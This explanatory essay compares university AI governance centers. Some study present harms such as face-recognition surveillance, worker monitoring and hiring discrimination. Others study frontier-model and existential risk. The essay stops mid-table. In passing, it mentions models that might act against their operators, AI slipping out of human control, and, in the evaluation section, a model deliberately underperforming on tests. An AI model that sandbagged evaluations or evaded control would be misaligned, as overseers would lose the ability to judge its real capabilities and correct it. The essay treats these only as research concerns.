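# Present Harms and Catastrophic Risk: How University AI Governance Centers Divide, and Where They Work Together

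## What are the two orientations, and which university centers hold them?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance* (2022), defines AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, plus the policy and research work meant to make it go well. Over the past two decades, universities in the United States and Britain have opened centers for such research. Some study the harm that AI systems do today to defendants, workers or people under police surveillance. Others study the most capable models and the chance that they lead to disasters, including human extinction. Several universities have both kinds of center.

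### What an AI governance center is

An AI governance center is a university unit, usually with outside funding, that studies how governments should regulate AI and how people should oversee and use it. The definition is loose, and most centers overlap with related kinds of institutions.

A department teaches and awards degrees. For instance, Oxford's politics department and law faculty will take the first students for a one-year master's degree in law, governance and AI in 2027–28, according to Oxford DPIR's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders*. A center usually has no curriculum and brings together people from several departments to work on a subject. But the Oxford Internet Institute, which runs a research programme on AI, government and policy, is a full department with doctoral students, and the much newer Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers doctoral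 studentships in the technical side of AI governance.

Governance centers mostly study AI systems that other people have built, whereas technical laboratories build the systems or the methods behind them. Some governance centers also do technical work to support their research. The Oxford Martin School's list of the initiative's recent publications includes a paper on test environments for evaluating the risks of frontier AI and a research agenda for auditing models through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is the most technical of the centers. It is largely a computer science group, but it is included here because it studies how to keep capable AI systems answerable to people.

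University AI governance centers most closely resemble think tanks, which write for legislators and officials and usually aren't part of a university. Two centers at Georgetown University call themselves think tanks. One is the law school's Center on Privacy & Technology, which uses the term in its *About Us*, and the other is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in the School of Foreign Service. By the Center on Privacy & Technology's account, the main benefit of being at a university is time, which lets its staff run long investigations and set the policy agenda instead of reacting to it. The university also supplies law students, whom the center trains to work with engineers and computer scientists.

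The centers' output varies as much as the centers themselves. Georgetown Law's *The Center on Privacy & Technology* gathers reports, white papers and scholarly articles into a single series, and the center's staff also draft proposals for legislators and campaign for those proposals alongside civil rights groups. Researchers from the Oxford Martin School have told Members of Parliament that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. Centers also supply people to government bodies. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) lists affiliates of the initiative in senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Safety Institute. For a small center, having affiliates in such roles may matter more than any paper, though the effect is hard to measure.

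### Two research agendas

A center has a *present-harms orientation* when its research agenda focuses on damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, worker monitoring and surveillance. Kate Crawford, a founder of the AI Now Institute, gave typical examples when it launched in 2017. In NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, she speaks of technologies that affect who gets insurance, who gets pulled out of line at the airport and who gets out of jail. A researcher might ask whether the risk score that a judge consults before releasing a defendant overstates the danger from Black defendants. The agenda also covers the companies behind these systems. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy treats the uncontrolled build-up of power by technology companies as a threat to democracy and the natural environment.

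A *catastrophic-risk orientation* is a research agenda centered on very large harms from advanced AI, including mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control. Its most extreme concern is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, helped make existential risk an academic subject. Much of the work now concerns *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. One question is what a company should have to show before releasing a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon or might act against its operators' instructions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) begins its list of research questions with a more general version, which is how developers of general-purpose AI can make responsible decisions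 about building and deploying it.

The two questions call for different evidence. Researchers studying present harms can use scores, court files and defendants' accounts. Researchers studying catastrophic risk hope never to observe the event they study, so they rely on tests, near misses and argument. Scholars who are good at working with one kind of evidence may well distrust the other, which probably causes some of the friction between the two orientations.

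### Why "AI ethics" and "AI safety" fit only roughly

Most people who write about the divide call its sides *AI ethics* and *AI safety*, the usual names of two research communities that only partly overlap with the two orientations. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis. AI safety work concerns what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, while AI ethics work concerns present technology: bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy, and energy use. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, but ethicists would probably recognize his description of their field. The difference is not obvious from the names. He recalls that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, admitted in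 2022 that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing.

The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" no longer fit well. Häggström wanted to drop them in 2024 because estimates of when AI might reach the critical level of capability had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin initiative have since addressed, as a current question, whether AI is slipping out of human control. They argue that current measurement tools cannot answer it but that better ones are within reach.

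The labels fit centers less well than they fit individual papers, partly because AI is often only part of what a center studies. Georgetown's privacy center works on surveillance whether or not it involves AI, and its work is better described as legal advocacy than as ethics. The Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at the University of California, Los Angeles, focuses on harm that internet technologies do to vulnerable communities, according to the university. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also covers climate change, disease and warfare, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk.

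CSET fits neither label. Its *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* describes a line of research on how the US government, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively, which is a question of national advantage. CSET's work on biotechnology, cybersecurity and the assessment of AI systems brings it closer to the catastrophic-risk side, because the worst cases in those fields are very large.

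Centers and their researchers often work outside their main orientation. The Oxford Martin initiative, which works mainly on frontier AI, has published papers on inequality and on taxing AI to limit its economic risks, and in 2024 it hosted the US deputy attorney general for a talk on AI in criminal justice. GovAI focuses mainly on security threats but also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy, because it considers the remedies for many AI risks intertwined. On the present-harms side, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two Oxford Internet Institute professors who work on data ethics and regulation, respond in *Expert Comment* to AI companies' warnings about existential risk. They argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more from companies now than promises of economic growth.

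*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for National Public Radio, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies in the wider AI debate, which many people see as having two camps. The two orientations are still useful for classifying university centers, as long as they describe a center's main agenda and not the views of everyone who works there.

### Eleven centers at five universities

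The orientations below are judgments about each center's main agenda. "Active" means that there were signs of work or current staff in 2026.

| Center | University and host unit | Founded | Main questions | Orientation | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Privacy & Technology | Georgetown, Law Center | 2014 | Whom do governments and companies watch, and who bears the cost? | Present harms | Active |
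| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Georgetown, Walsh School of Foreign Service | 2019 | What do AI and other new technologies mean for security? | National security, nearer to catastrophic risk | Active; recruiting in September |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Oxford; itself a department | 2001 | How do the internet and AI affect society and government? | Mainly present harms | Active |
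| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | What could end or transform human civilization? | Catastrophic risk | Closed April 16, 2024 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford, Oxford Martin School | 2023 | Which rules, standards and tests does frontier AI need? | Mainly catastrophic risk | Active |
| Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | Cambridge, Institute for Sustainability Leadership | About 2020 | How can democracies hold technology companies to account? | Present harms | Active; changed host in July |
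| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | 2012 | How can humanity avoid extinction or the collapse of civilization? | Catastrophic risk | Active |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | 2016 | What are the nature, ethics and impact of AI? | Both | Active |
| Institute for Technology and Humanity | Cambridge; umbrella for CSER, CFI and a third center | 2023 | How does technology change societies, and how can people shape the change? | Both | Active |
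| Center for Critical Internet Inquiry | UCLA; director in information, gender and labor studies | By 2019 | How do internet technologies harm vulnerable communities? | Present harms | Director in post in August |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley, electrical engineering and computer sciences | 2016 | How can designers keep capable AI systems beneficial to people? | Catastrophic risk | Not confirmed |

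The founding date of UCLA's center is the hardest to establish, but the center was already running in November 2019. That month, the Knight Foundation chose Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts for a study of internet governance across 22 institutions, according to UCLA Department of African American Studies' *UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry Supported by The Knight Foundation* (2019). MyNewsLA's *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* (2020) names the two as the center's co-founders, and UCLA's staff profile *Sarah T. Roberts* still lists Roberts as its faculty director.

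Georgetown, Oxford and Cambridge each have centers of both orientations, and at Georgetown these belong to different schools. Cambridge has gone furthest in combining them. In November 2023 it launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brings together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (*Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*). CFI itself grew out of CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, worked on the proposal that won CFI's founding grant. He said the new center would place CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI in a broader context, with themes including responsible development and autonomous weapons. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes CFI's scope as both short term and long term.

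Being housed together is weak evidence that two centers share research, though. CFI and CSER do run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, but it aims to shape the long-term impacts of AI, with attention to lasting or extreme effects on society, which CSER already worked on. A project in which people who study discrimination or surveillance worked with people who study catastrophe would be better evidence that the two orientations mix.

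Centers also change hosts. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2022) was part of Cambridge's research center for the arts, social sciences and humanities. In July 2026 it joined the university's Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL). CISL's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) presents the move as a way to help businesses through the AI transition. The center's researchers have warned of corporate power, and their new host has a global network of business leaders. They may reach more companies through it, or they may soften their criticism, but it is too early to tell.

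### Centers that left the university

Two of the best-known names in the field no longer belong on a list of university centers, one from each orientation.

Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched AI Now at New York University in November 2017 with the support of six of the university's schools, including engineering, law, business and education. They also brought in the American Civil Liberties Union and other civil society groups to help direct the work toward the communities that AI affects most. The AI Now Institute has been an independent organization since mid-2022. It is funded by foundations and takes no corporate donations. A nonprofit called Aspiration, its fiscal sponsor, receives and administers its funds. Its staff look for openings in policy and try to use them quickly, which is nearly the opposite of what Georgetown's privacy center values about being in a university. Its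 interests have also widened, and its staff now includes an adviser on safety and security and a national security fellow, roles closer to CSET's focus.

GovAI succeeded a research group on the global politics of AI that began at Yale in 2016 and a governance program that began at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the center in 2018 as part of FHI. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021, three years before Oxford closed FHI. Neither GovAI nor AI Now explains in its own short history why it left its university.

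Both continued much of their earlier work. GovAI runs fellowships, and its researchers have published in *Science* and in *International Organization*, a leading journal of international relations. Personal ties to Oxford also remained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists Ben Garfinkel, who leads GovAI, among its researchers, along with Toby Ord, a philosopher who did much of his work on existential risk at FHI. The initiative began in September 2023, according to the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), seven months before FHI closed. Anyone who counts only university units will therefore miss part of both research communities, and may mistake what was partly a change of employer for the end or beginning of a research effort.

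## What do the centers that study discrimination, labor and surveillance do?

Researchers at these centers usually start with a system that a police force, an employer or a government office already uses. They find out how it works and whom it affects, often from documents or testimony that its owner did not volunteer. Then they push for a rule. How they get their evidence depends a lot on who owns the system.

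### Surveillance: what police and immigration records show

In 2016 Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology finished a year-long investigation of how American police use face recognition, software that compares a photograph with a database of known faces. The center relied mainly on public-records requests, which government agencies are legally required to answer. According to its *Methodology*, staff sent an initial 106 requests to police forces known to have tried the technology and to the 50 largest forces in the country. They asked for manuals, contracts, audits and the legal standard officers must meet before running a search. Ninety agencies gave substantive answers, totaling more than 15,000 pages. The center also interviewed officials and engineers, and surveyed the relevant laws of all 50 states.

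The resulting report, *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), found that police could search a face recognition network containing more than half of American adults. People could be in the network without ever having been arrested, because police and the FBI could scan driver's license and ID photos from 26 states. The 26-state figure comes from Georgetown Law's press release, *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016). Of the 52 agencies that acknowledged using the technology, one had legislative approval and none required a warrant. One agency provided evidence that it audited its officers' searches for misuse.

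The center also argued that the technology would harm African Americans most. It cited a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, in which face recognition was less accurate on African Americans, women and young people. Unequal arrest rates also put more Black people into mug shot databases, so the software was most likely to search the same group it was most likely to misidentify. But the center had no error rates from police use, and it did not grade racial bias in its scorecard of 25 agencies.

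The findings have other gaps, most of which the center acknowledges. *Findings & Scorecard* warns that many records were partial or redacted and that some errors were inevitable. The New York City Police Department, the country's largest, refused the request completely. If an agency neither sent audit records nor refused to, the center assumed it did no audits, so more agencies may have done them than the one it counted.

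By the center's own account, the report had an unusually clear effect on policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software for the US government, added regular tests for demographic bias. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the FBI's use of the technology. In Vermont, the American Civil Liberties Union used the research to end the state's face recognition searches of license photos. This was the strongest of the three results because it stopped a practice. Wrongful arrests continued elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

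*American Dragnet* (2022) used the same method to study how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a federal agency, finds the people it arrests and deports. The center's staff and students filed over 200 records requests with motor vehicle departments, police agencies and the largest utilities. They also went through more than 100,000 ICE spending transactions from 2008 to 2021, as the report's *Methodology* describes. They picked out surveillance purchases by hand, then trained an algorithm on those to help find more.

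ICE had spent about $2.8 billion on surveillance, data collection and data sharing over those years. It had used face recognition on the license photos of about a third of American adults, and it could learn the new address of roughly three in four adults when they connected their gas, electricity, phone or internet. The utility data reached ICE through several companies, and few customers can have known about it. The National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange, a trade group, held customer records from many utilities. The credit bureau Equifax sold those records on, and ICE searched them through a contract with the data broker Thomson Reuters.

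The center thought this too serious to hold until publication, so it gave the story to *The Washington Post* in February 2021. Two immigrant rights groups and Senator Ron Wyden then pressed NCTUE, which told Equifax that October to stop selling the data, covering more than 170 million people. Wyden's office confirms in *Wyden Urges CFPB to Protect Americans’ Privacy* that the sales ended. When the full report came out, NCTUE (2022) complained that it used incomplete information, saying that since October 2021 no law enforcement agency could get the data without a warrant, subpoena or other legal process. The center's account includes the October change, so the two sides seem to disagree more about whether to present the utility finding in the past tense than about the facts.

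Other successes were easier to get around. The center helped pass a Maryland law that protects driver records from warrantless disclosure to immigration authorities. But soon after Oregon legislators cut off the state's data disclosures to ICE, the state's motor vehicle department signed agreements to sell license records to the two main brokers that supply ICE.

By 2025 the center had lost faith in this kind of reform at the federal level. It re-released *American Dragnet* with no new findings but a new *Foreword, May 2025*, which calls the hope of being saved by policy change "soothing nonsense." The foreword describes privacy as a right to come together, rather than the usual American idea of a right to be left alone. Events have since moved in the direction the center feared. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reports a Department of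 Homeland Security plan to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use.

The center still files records requests. Its newest project, *Raiding the Genome* (2024, updated in 2025 and July 2026), tracks the DNA that Homeland Security takes from people it detains and sends to the FBI's criminal database. The database's index of detainees grew from about 23,000 profiles in August 2016 to more than 3.3 million in December 2025. Some of those people should not have been in the index even under the government's own rules. In *New analysis reveals Customs & Border Patrol took DNA* (2025), the center counted over 2,000 samples taken from US citizens between 2020 and 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*, the latest records show that border officials sent the FBI profiles of 492 children under 14 in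 about a year. Department documents had described routine collection as starting at age 14.

### Labor: asking the workers

Public-records laws do not cover most private employers, so researchers who study work have to get their evidence from workers, contracts and whatever companies choose to share.

The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, studies working conditions in general, but its Technology and Work Program fits the definition of an AI governance center. The program exists to give worker organizations and policymakers research on technological change (UC Berkeley Labor Center, *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, 2023). In its best-known report, *Data and Algorithms at Work* (2021), Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman examine what happens to workers when employers collect data about them and use software to monitor or manage them. Their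 journal article, *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights* (2023), develops the argument by examining such systems across a range of industries. It identifies potential harms including discrimination, loss of skill, unsafe work speeds and loss of dignity. Because it finds the systems almost unregulated, it argues that workers need new rights over the technology.

The Labor Center's researchers interviewed a school bus driver who complained that cameras installed to protect children now point straight at the drivers. Steffens quotes the complaint in testimony to a House committee. An interview like this shows how a safety device can become a monitoring device without anyone announcing it, but not how often that happens. The journal article likewise lists possible harms without estimating how many workers suffer each.

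State legislators have since taken up the subject. PYMNTS, a trade publication, cited a Labor Center analysis in reporting that more than 350 state bills on workplace technology were under consideration in 2025. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) describes a recent shift after years in which policymakers rarely put workers first. It is hard to say how much of the shift is due to Berkeley's research. Some of the proposals go well beyond notice and consent. The version of the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) that members considered in May would stop employers from using surveillance tools to infer a worker's emotions or draw conclusions from the way a worker walks.

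The Labor Center has also compiled examples of union contract provisions on new workplace technology, a remedy that doesn't require legislation. Equitable Growth (2026) calls this an important effort. Unions have long bargained for limits on invasive technology or for a say before an employer introduces it, and negotiators can copy clauses from the collection. The collection is much less useful to the large majority of American private-sector workers, who have no union.

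Fairwork, a program at the Oxford Internet Institute, publicly grades companies. It covers platforms for ride-hailing, delivery, cleaning and online freelancing, where an app assigns the work and often sets the pay. The institute estimates in *Fairer gig work* that low pay and weak protections in such work affect around 84 million people worldwide. Fairwork checks each platform against five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. For its German ratings, Fairwork (2025) combined desk research with worker interviews and evidence that the platforms submitted.

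Fairwork scores each platform out of ten. When Fairwork (2021) first rated eleven platforms in Britain, the scores ran from zero to eight. This spread matters because a company can hardly say that decent conditions are impossible in its business if a rival already offers them. Fairwork (2026) rated seven platforms in Germany. One stands out for legal minimum pay and social protection, while most of the others failed to show that they meet the standards.

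A platform earns a point only when there is evidence that it meets a standard, so a zero can mean either that conditions are terrible or that the company did not cooperate and its workers could not provide the missing evidence. This is a sensible way to treat firms that control most of the information, but two platforms with the same low score may treat their workers quite differently.

Fairwork's direct influence on companies is easier to see than Berkeley's on legislatures. Since 2023 it has persuaded eight online-work platforms to make 56 changes, including to contracts and pay transparency, according to HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*. The changes could reach up to two million workers, but that figure doesn't measure how many are better off. Only seven of the 16 platforms that Fairwork rated in 2025 had policies against health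 risks such as burnout and back pain, Startups Magazine reported. Fairwork concludes that voluntary measures are not enough and wants binding rules.

### Discrimination: what one number can and cannot show

Discrimination can be harder to see than surveillance or low pay, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated anyone else. Researchers therefore compare outcomes across groups. In American employment practice, the usual first step is to calculate the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, group B's ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this tool would deserve a closer look.

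The ratio shows how much the tool's outcomes differ by group, but not why. It does not include applicants' qualifications or whether the people selected went on to do the job well. It also does not reflect the number of applicants. If each group has ten applicants and the tool picks three from one and two from the other, a single different decision would close the gap. With 900 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the gap is 90 people, and chance is a very poor explanation.

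Even with large numbers, the ratio can mislead. Suppose the 900 applicants in each group applied for two kinds of job at the same company:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Office jobs | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 1.00 |
| All jobs | 270 of 900 (30%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 0.67 |

For each job, the tool selects both groups at the same rate. The overall gap arises only because more of group B applied for jobs that were harder to get. An employer would say this makes the tool fair. But if the company showed its warehouse advertisements mostly to group A, the split between jobs is part of the problem, and looking at each job separately hides it.

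The choice of comparison is a legal and moral question as much as a statistical one. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) makes roughly this point. The two Oxford Internet Institute professors who responded to companies' warnings about existential risk co-wrote it. The paper compares the statistical fairness measures that computer scientists use with the way the European Court of Justice decides discrimination cases. European law depends heavily on context and leaves a lot to judges' interpretation, so a company cannot take a threshold from the case law and program it into a model.

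They still proposed a measure, *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, within categories that a court might accept as relevant. In the example, group B makes up 53% of all rejected applicants but only 40% of those selected, a disparity of 13 percentage points. Within the warehouse jobs, it makes up a third of both, and within the office jobs, two thirds of both, so the conditional disparity is zero. The measure gives courts consistent evidence, and a judge can look at both numbers and decide whether the job category is a legitimate explanation.

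*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by the same three authors, goes further. Many popular fairness measures check whether a model makes errors at equal rates for each group, where an "error" is a departure from past decisions. If past managers favored men, a model that copies their decisions equally faithfully for men and women will pass. The paper calls such measures bias preserving and warns that using them can create a case of discrimination under EU law. It recommends measures that do not treat the past as neutral and provides a checklist for choosing one. The argument is strong when the training data record human judgments, such as whom a manager hired. It applies less neatly when they record something closer to fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, though even that can reflect earlier unequal treatment.

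This work seems to have reached engineers faster than courts. Amazon built conditional demographic disparity into its software for detecting bias in models.

While it was still part of New York University, the AI Now Institute worked on what should happen before a government starts using such a tool. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out a procedure for public agencies. An agency reviews a system before buying it, then tells the public what the system is for and publishes its own assessment of the likely effects. People can comment, and they have a set period to challenge the agency on due process grounds. The agency has to renew the assessment over time. The procedure is modeled on environmental impact assessments, according to the institute's summary, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*.

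The main weakness of algorithmic impact assessments is that, like environmental assessments, they may not stop a harmful project. In the United States, an agency can usually complete an environmental assessment, acknowledge serious damage and build the road anyway. Much depends on whether outsiders have the access and expertise to challenge what an agency writes about itself, and vendors often use trade secrecy to prevent that. In 2019, Canada's federal government adopted a directive that requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate decisions, although the shared name does not prove that AI Now's proposal led to the directive.

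AI Now's agenda has since moved toward work and economic power. Amba Kak, who co-leads the institute, told a Senate committee in written testimony that it focuses on the social and economic impacts of AI. *Algorithmic Management* argues that software that directs workers devalues their work and threatens their ability to organize, harms that would remain even if the software treated every group alike. The institute's 2026 report on nursing is about apps that offer hospital shifts to nurses much as Uber offers rides to drivers. According to press coverage that AI Now has collected, algorithms help set the nurses' pay and handle account deactivations.

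### Why better models would not be enough

Researchers at these centers think a system's harm comes partly from the model, partly from the institution that uses it, and partly from how little power the people subject to it have to refuse. A more accurate face recognition system would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it would also make ICE's searches of license photos more effective, which the Georgetown center would consider a change for the worse. By the same reasoning, a camera that tracks bus drivers perfectly could be worse than one that makes mistakes.

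That explains why they propose so few technical fixes. A right to see and contest a decision gives individuals some power, and collective bargaining gives some to a workforce. Bans are for uses that the researchers think no safeguard can make acceptable. All of these depend on somebody enforcing them, and the Oregon license sales show that enforcement can't be taken for granted.

These centers document real harms that others can usually verify. But documented cases rarely show how often a harm occurs. Nine wrongful arrests are too many, yet without knowing how many searches the police ran, nobody can say whether the technology is getting safer. Because the centers study systems already in use, their evidence also comes late. That delay is tolerable when a state can still end the practice, as Vermont did, but much less so for a disaster that might happen only once.

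### Frontier models in recent work

None of these centers has made frontier models its main subject. Writing as executive director of the Georgetown center, Tucker (2022) announced in *Artifice and Intelligence* that the center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence," "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. The center's recent projects are about databases and the agencies that supply their data.

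The Berkeley researchers mention frontier models mainly because they compete with workers for legislators' attention. Khan and Bernhardt list the existential risks of these models, along with consumer privacy, among the issues that policymakers have typically worried about instead of workers. At Oxford, Fairwork has started to study the labor that goes into AI. The Global Recruiter quotes Jonas Valente, who co-leads Fairwork's research on online work, as saying that workers on online platforms are the invisible ones who make AI systems possible. Fairwork's 2026 publication list includes an evaluation of the company Tinkogroup as part of the AI supply chain. AI Now has come closest to the work of the centers that study catastrophic risk, with its adviser on safety and security, but its 2026 report on nursing apps is about people whom software already manages.

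## What do the centers that study frontier and existential risk do?

Researchers who study catastrophic risk draw on history, mathematical models, expert workshops and tests of current AI systems. Some also track what armies and companies are buying. Most of their advice is about what governments and AI developers should do before anything goes wrong.

### Risk analysis at Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute treated AI as one of many things that could decide humanity's future. Its list of key papers covers topics from engineered pathogens to the search for extraterrestrial life. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), a paper on that list by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids,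 could be. If those causes had a probability *p* of killing everyone in any given year, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 200,000. With *p* at 1 in 14,000, that chance is less than one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. With *p* at 1 in 87,000, it is about 10%, so a risk that high is unlikely but possible.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which may bias the result, as institute researchers had pointed out in 2010. It doesn't work for AI, because people have lived with asteroids throughout their history but with capable AI for only a few years.

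The institute's researchers therefore often turned to theory. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, is a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. A disaster can become more likely when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know how far along their rivals are. Researchers can use a model like this to identify what would make a race more dangerous, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is in the real world.

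*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) addresses the more practical question of how society can forecast, prevent and limit harm from people who deliberately use AI to attack others. Its 26 authors included researchers from FHI, Cambridge's CSER, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The paper covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

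One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and writes a message to fool that person. This takes a lot of work, so criminals had to choose between sending a few good messages and many bad ones. The authors expected AI to let criminals send many good ones. They also expected new physical attacks, such as swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and political uses, such as mass analysis of surveillance data and propaganda aimed at individuals.

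The political part of the report overlaps with what Georgetown's privacy center studies. But the report excludes algorithmic bias, which it classes as unintentional misuse that had already received more attention. It also excludes mass unemployment and races between AI developers, which it describes as real and urgent but beyond its scope.

They mostly recommended that policymakers, AI researchers and security experts work together. Their boldest idea, which they raised without endorsing, was that AI researchers might assess the risks of some results before publishing them, as people in biotechnology and computer security already do.

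The report's influence is easier to trace through its contributors' later careers than through laws. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, later helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, became CSET's interim executive director in 2025. Five years after the report, its lead authors, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, contributed to a proposal for regulating frontier models.

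### A proposal for regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines how governments should regulate models that might have dangerous abilities nobody has found yet. Its 24 authors argued mainly by analogy with other dangerous industries and discussed a draft at a workshop. The lead author was at GovAI, which had by then left Oxford. The co-authors included Avin, from CSER, and Robert Trager, who now co-leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

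They saw three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models can spread through theft, leaks or open release. They proposed setting safety standards, making developers report to regulators, and enforcing the standards, possibly with licenses. A license to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A license to develop one would be closer to the American rules for experimental aircraft or for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive but might become justified if later models posed risks above a high threshold of severity.

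Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the authors, which is a reason for some suspicion, since a licensing system can protect large companies from smaller rivals. The paper acknowledges this risk and the risk that regulators will come to serve the industry they oversee. The authors also disagreed about how to define a frontier model. Some preferred to define it by whether it advances the state of the art, because a definition based on dangerous capabilities requires someone to assess the danger before knowing whether the rules apply.

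Other researchers soon cited the paper. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) refers to it for an overview of possible requirements, alongside guidance from the British government, the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order. These measures resemble the paper's proposal, but that does not prove that officials took their ideas from the paper.

### From threat model to safeguard

Much of the work on frontier models argues from a hypothetical disaster to a rule for developers. Biological weapons are the usual example.

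Researchers begin with a *threat model*, a description of how someone or something could cause very large harm. In one example, a small group that wants to start a pandemic has money and some equipment but nobody who knows how to make the pathogen, and an AI model supplies the missing knowledge. Whether this is realistic depends on what has been stopping such groups. A chatbot could matter a great deal if they have lacked knowledge, but would help less if they have lacked laboratory skill. No one has caused a pandemic with the help of AI, so biologists and security experts have to judge from failed plots and their own experience. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

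A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a model could contribute to that harm. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could cause without it. A model that repeats a textbook would not reach the threshold, while one that corrects a novice's mistakes might. Deciding what counts as significant takes judgment. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure and can stand in for capability, but a fixed number goes out of date because better data and algorithms can produce a more capable model with less computing power.

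An *evaluation* then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly the results change. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. By the time of the report they completed half, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do tasks usually requiring more than ten years of experience. In chemistry and biology, models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some specialized knowledge.

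A good score shows that a model can do something, but a bad score is weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose testers try 30 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fail every time. A model that provides them on 9% of attempts would still pass this test about 6% of the time, and people will make far more than 30 attempts on a popular model. The testers may also have missed a better prompt, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Testers have to judge how hard to try and what real-world danger the test represents, because nobody can stage the real event to check.

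If the model passes the threshold, the developer has to apply a *safeguard*. Anderljung and colleagues suggest four levels:

| Assessed risk | Their example | Response |
|---|---|---|
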